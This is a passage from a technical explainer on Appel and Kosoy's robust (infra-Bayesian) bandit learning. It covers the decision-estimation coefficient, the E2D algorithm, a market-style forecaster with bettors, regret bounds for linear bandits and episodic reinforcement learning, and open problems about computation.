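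For example, let H1 guarantee that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.7 and allow anything for arm 2, and let H2 do the reverse. The forecast is 0.5 for both arms, and ε² = 0.001. If the learner always plays arm 1, it learns nothing about H2, so the opponent puts all the weight on H2 and the coefficient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the learner plays each arm with probability 0.5, each hypothesis has an average squared distance of about 0.021/2 = 0.0105. The opponent can then use a total weight of at most 0.001/0.0105 ≈ 0.095, so the coefficient falls to about 0.095 × 0.2 = 0.019.

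Forecasts close to 0.7 are harder for the learner. If the forecast for both arms is 0.7 − 1.8ε, the expected loss is smaller, but the hypotheses are so close to the forecast that the opponent can use its full weight, which makes the coefficient about 1.8ε, or 0.058 in this example.

Appel and Kosoy also prove that the coefficient is the minimum, over all prices γ > 0, of

max(0, min over p of max over H of [V(H) − Σₐ p(a) r̂(a) − γ Σₐ p(a) D²(P̂(a) → H(a))]) + γε².

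Here γ is the amount of regret the learner accepts per unit of information. The proof uses Sion's theorem, as does the proof of the minimax theorem for regret.

### The algorithm

The algorithm is called E2D, for "estimations to decisions". It relies on a separate estimator for the forecasts and repeats three steps.

1. The estimator forecasts the outcome distribution of every arm.
2. E2D computes the probabilities p that attain the minimum in the coefficient, counting only the remaining hypotheses, and draws an arm from p.
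3. After the learner has seen the outcome, E2D drops every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the forecasts, averaged over the arm probabilities used, exceeds a limit β.

The limit β must be large enough that the total squared distance for a true hypothesis stays below it with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimator must also guarantee, with the same probability, that the forecast rewards exceed the actual expected rewards by at most α in total. Accurate forecasts are enough with exact probabilities, but with credal sets a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high, as an example from Appel and Kosoy shows. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm always yields 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9. The forecast fits the hypothesis perfectly, but it is too high by 0.1 in every round.

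With ε = √(β/T), the maximin regret of E2D under every hypothesis is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where dec(ε) is now the coefficient for the worst possible forecast. To prove this, let H be the true hypothesis.

1. In each round, the regret is V(H) minus the forecast reward, plus the forecast reward minus the actual expected reward. The second difference adds up to at most α.

2. Let dₜ be the average squared distance from the forecast to H in round t. The opponent could give H a weight of 1 if dₜ ≤ ε², and of ε²/dₜ otherwise. The first difference is therefore at most dec(ε) times the larger of 1 and dₜ/ε², which is at most dec(ε)(1 + dₜ/ε²).

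3. The dₜ add up to at most β, and β/ε² = T. The first differences therefore add up to at most 2T·dec(ε).

4. Each of the two guarantees fails with probability at most δ, and a failure costs at most T. This adds 2Tδ.

If the coefficient is proportional to ε, as in the two-arm example, the first term is of order √(βT). This bound is poor for two arms. With 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.01 and the estimator described below, 2T·1.8ε alone is about 900, while EXP3's bound is 167. E2D is useful when there are too many arms for EXP3 and the hypotheses relate the arms to one another.

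Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the bound holds for each of them. If an arm's rate never falls below 0.65, the hypotheses "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.65" are both true, so the learner must come close to earning 0.65 per round. As Appel and Kosoy point out, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis therefore takes advantage of environments that are not adversarial. In the interval bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent ignored the rewards of arm 1 because its only hypothesis guaranteed 0.3. Adding hypotheses with higher guarantees for arm 1 would give a low-regret learner a reason to try it.

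### A forecaster that works like a market

Appel and Kosoy's estimator is modeled on a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the odds serve as a forecast. They credit the idea to work on defensive forecasting by Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, work on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and colleagues, and an earlier paper by Kosoy.

The market has one bettor for each hypothesis, one pessimistic bettor, and one bettor who always bets on the uniform distribution. Their starting wealth is the prior and adds up to 1. With N hypotheses, each hypothesis's bettor starts with 1/(2N), the pessimistic bettor with almost 1/2, and the uniform bettor with the tiny remainder. The uniform bettor keeps every forecast probability above 0.

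For each arm, the forecast is the distribution P̂ that minimizes

Σ_H wealth(H) · 2D²(P̂ → H(a)) + wealth(pessimist) · s · (expected reward under P̂),

where s = √(ln 2 / T), or 1/2 in very short games. The forecast is thus a compromise between the hypotheses, which the pessimistic bettor pulls toward lower rewards.

When the outcome o arrives, the estimator multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis's bettor by

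√(μ(o)/P̂(o)) + D²(P̂ → H(a)),

where μ is the member of the credal set closest to the forecast. It multiplies the pessimistic bettor's wealth by 1 + s(forecast reward − actual reward). That bettor gains whenever the forecast was too high.

The table shows one round for a single arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0, with T = 100. The forecast probability of a reward of 1 is 0.561, but it would be 0.602 without the pessimistic bettor.

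| Bettor | Wealth before | Wealth after a reward of 1 | Wealth after a reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.7" | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.209 |
| "At most 0.5" | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.267 |
| Pessimistic | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.523 |

Apart from rounding, each column adds up to 1 because of how the forecast is chosen. The forecast minimizes a smooth convex function, so shifting a little probability toward any outcome leaves the function unchanged to first order. For outcome o, this means the wealth-weighted average of the multipliers for o is exactly 1. Total wealth therefore stays at 1 whatever happens, and no bettor can own more than that.

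The bettor for a true hypothesis tends to gain wealth whenever the forecast conflicts with that hypothesis, so conservation of wealth limits how often and how strongly they can conflict. Let mₜ be this bettor's multiplier in round t, and let dₜ be the average squared distance, as before.

1. The bettor starts with 1/(2N) and ends with at most 1, so the product of all the mₜ is at most 2N.

2. Leaving out the second part of the multiplier, 1/mₜ is at most √(P̂(o)/μ(o)). The actual distribution of o belongs to the credal set, and μ is the point of that convex set closest to the forecast, so a small move from μ toward the actual distribution cannot bring it closer. Working out this condition shows that the average of √(P̂(o)/μ(o)) under the actual distribution is at most its average under μ, which is Σₒ √(P̂(o)μ(o)) = 1 − D²(P̂ → H(a)).

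3. Averaged over the learner's choice of arm as well, 1/mₜ is therefore at most 1 − dₜ, which is at most exp(−dₜ). Hence the product of the factors exp(dₜ)/mₜ is at most 1 on average, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

4. With probability at least 1 − δ, exp(Σₜ dₜ) is then at most 2N/δ.

Taking logarithms gives the limit β = ln(2N/δ), which does not grow with T.

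The same argument gives α. The pessimistic bettor starts with about half of all wealth, so it can at most double its money. The total by which forecast rewards exceed actual rewards is therefore at most (ln 2)/s + sT, which is 2√(T ln 2) for the chosen s. Random fluctuations add at most √(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, α is about 167 + 303 = 470.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule and exponential weights

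Bayes' rule can also be described as a market in which each hypothesis is a bettor and its weight is its wealth. The forecast P̂ is the wealth-weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, and after outcome o, the wealth of hypothesis i is multiplied by Pᵢ(o)/P̂(o). Total wealth stays at 1, so a bettor who starts with w(i) can't end with more than 1, which gives the earlier log-loss bound of ln(1/w(i)).

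Exponential weights on the log loss with η = 1/2 multiplies each weight by √Pᵢ(o) and then rescales all the weights. Appel and Kosoy's multiplier contains the same square root, but the added distance and the choice of forecast make rescaling unnecessary. The table compares the multipliers when the forecast probability of a reward of 1 is 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Rule | After a reward of 1 | After a reward of 0 |
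|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 | Bayes | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Exactly 0.7 | Appel and Kosoy | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Appel and Kosoy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The market moves about half as far as Bayes' rule after a single observation. In the last row, the hypothesis allows the forecast, so its bettor neither gains nor loses. Bayes' rule has no multiplier for this hypothesis because the hypothesis doesn't give the observation a single probability.

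Appel and Kosoy describe their bound on β as close to the one for Bayesian updating. For 1,024 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, ln(2N/δ) is 12.2. Of this, 6.9 is ln N, which also appears in the Bayesian log-loss bound. Another 0.7 comes from giving half the wealth to the pessimistic bettor, and the remaining 4.6 from requiring the guarantee to hold in a single run with 99 percent probability instead of on average.

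Unlike the infra-Bayesian update described earlier, this update has no offsets. The prior also has less influence on the decision. It affects the forecasts, but E2D then guards against every remaining hypothesis, however little wealth its bettor has.

To handle infinitely many hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite set such that every hypothesis is within some small distance of a member, and enlarge each member's credal sets to include everything within that distance. If a hypothesis is true, the enlarged version of the nearby member is also true, so the market can run on the finite set. If hypotheses specified exact probabilities instead of credal sets, the nearby member would usually be false. With the enlarged finite set, β grows only like the dimension times ln T for sets of hypotheses with finite dimension.

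### The resulting bounds

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The episodic problem has n states, b actions and T episodes of m steps each.

| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | Z²(1/S + 1)R√(WT), Kosoy | Z(1/S + 1)R√(WT) |
| Robust episodic reinforcement learning | m²(nb)^(1/3) T^(2/3), Tian and colleagues | m√(n³bT) |

Published versions of the earlier linear bound differ in their dependence on W. Kosoy's article gives W^(5/6), while Appel and Kosoy attribute √W to her. Her thesis proves W^(5/6) for general outcome sets, and replaces this factor with √(W ln(B/W)) when the number of possible outcomes, B, is finite. Appel and Kosoy assume finitely many outcomes, so √W is correct for their setting, apart from the logarithm.

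The new linear bound has two factors of √Z, one from the decision-estimation coefficient and one from β. The resulting factor of Z is the best possible dependence on the dimension for ordinary linear bandits, where IUCB's bound was of order Z²√T.

Kosoy's example of a doctor adjusting drug doses shows how much the new bound improves on the earlier one. Five unknown numbers describe the patient. One gives the chance of the first symptom, and four give the chance of another symptom in each combination of the remaining two. The hypotheses leave the third symptom unspecified. Kosoy finds Z = 10, W = 5, S = 1 and R at most 12. With rewards in [0,1], the earlier bound is about 5,400√T and the new one about 540√T. Regret can't exceed T, so the earlier bound is informative only after about 29 million months and the new one after 288,000 months, or 24,000 years. Both bounds mainly show how regret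 grows, and the algorithms' actual regret may be much smaller.

In the episodic problem, each episode is one round, each policy is an arm, and the observation is everything that happened in the episode. Each state and action has a credal set for the next state and reward. These sets can have any convex shape, which makes the set of hypotheses too large for the market, so Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a much weaker one. For every step and state, the weaker hypothesis specifies one action and a lower limit on the expected value, after that action, of the reward plus some function of the next state. The function can be the total reward the learner can still guarantee from the next state. The weaker hypothesis places no constraint on what follows any other action. It is true whenever the original is, and it guarantees the same total, so low regret under it implies low regret under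 the original.

The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. One factor of m in the earlier bound's m² comes from a different assumption about the size of rewards. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds n⁷b, which is about 156,000 episodes for the earlier game with 5 states and 2 actions.

### Learnability and open problems

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if, for some q < 1, some algorithm has regret of order at most T^q under every hypothesis. E2D learns the problem if the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimator's α and β grow more slowly than some power of T with exponent below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem.

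The upper and lower bounds agree on whether learning is possible, but not on how fast. The next table shows how regret grows for three rates, ignoring estimation errors and logarithms.

| Coefficient | Regret of E2D at most | Regret of any algorithm at least |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

With exact probabilities, the known lower bound is much closer to the upper bound. Kosoy also doesn't know whether regret for linear problems has to depend on W.

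A larger practical obstacle is computation. Neither paper bounds the running time of its algorithm. Computing the market's forecast for one arm is a convex minimization problem, which is manageable when there are few outcomes and hypotheses. But E2D needs forecasts for all arms and then has to solve a game between arm probabilities and hypotheses in every round, which is especially hard when the arms are policies because there are so many of them. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm for the episodic problem has regret of order √T with a factor polynomial in m, n and b. They cite an algorithm by Xie and colleagues that does this for two-player games, but it requires observing the opponent's actions, which a learner usually can't do when its "opponent" is only the unpredictable part of its environment.
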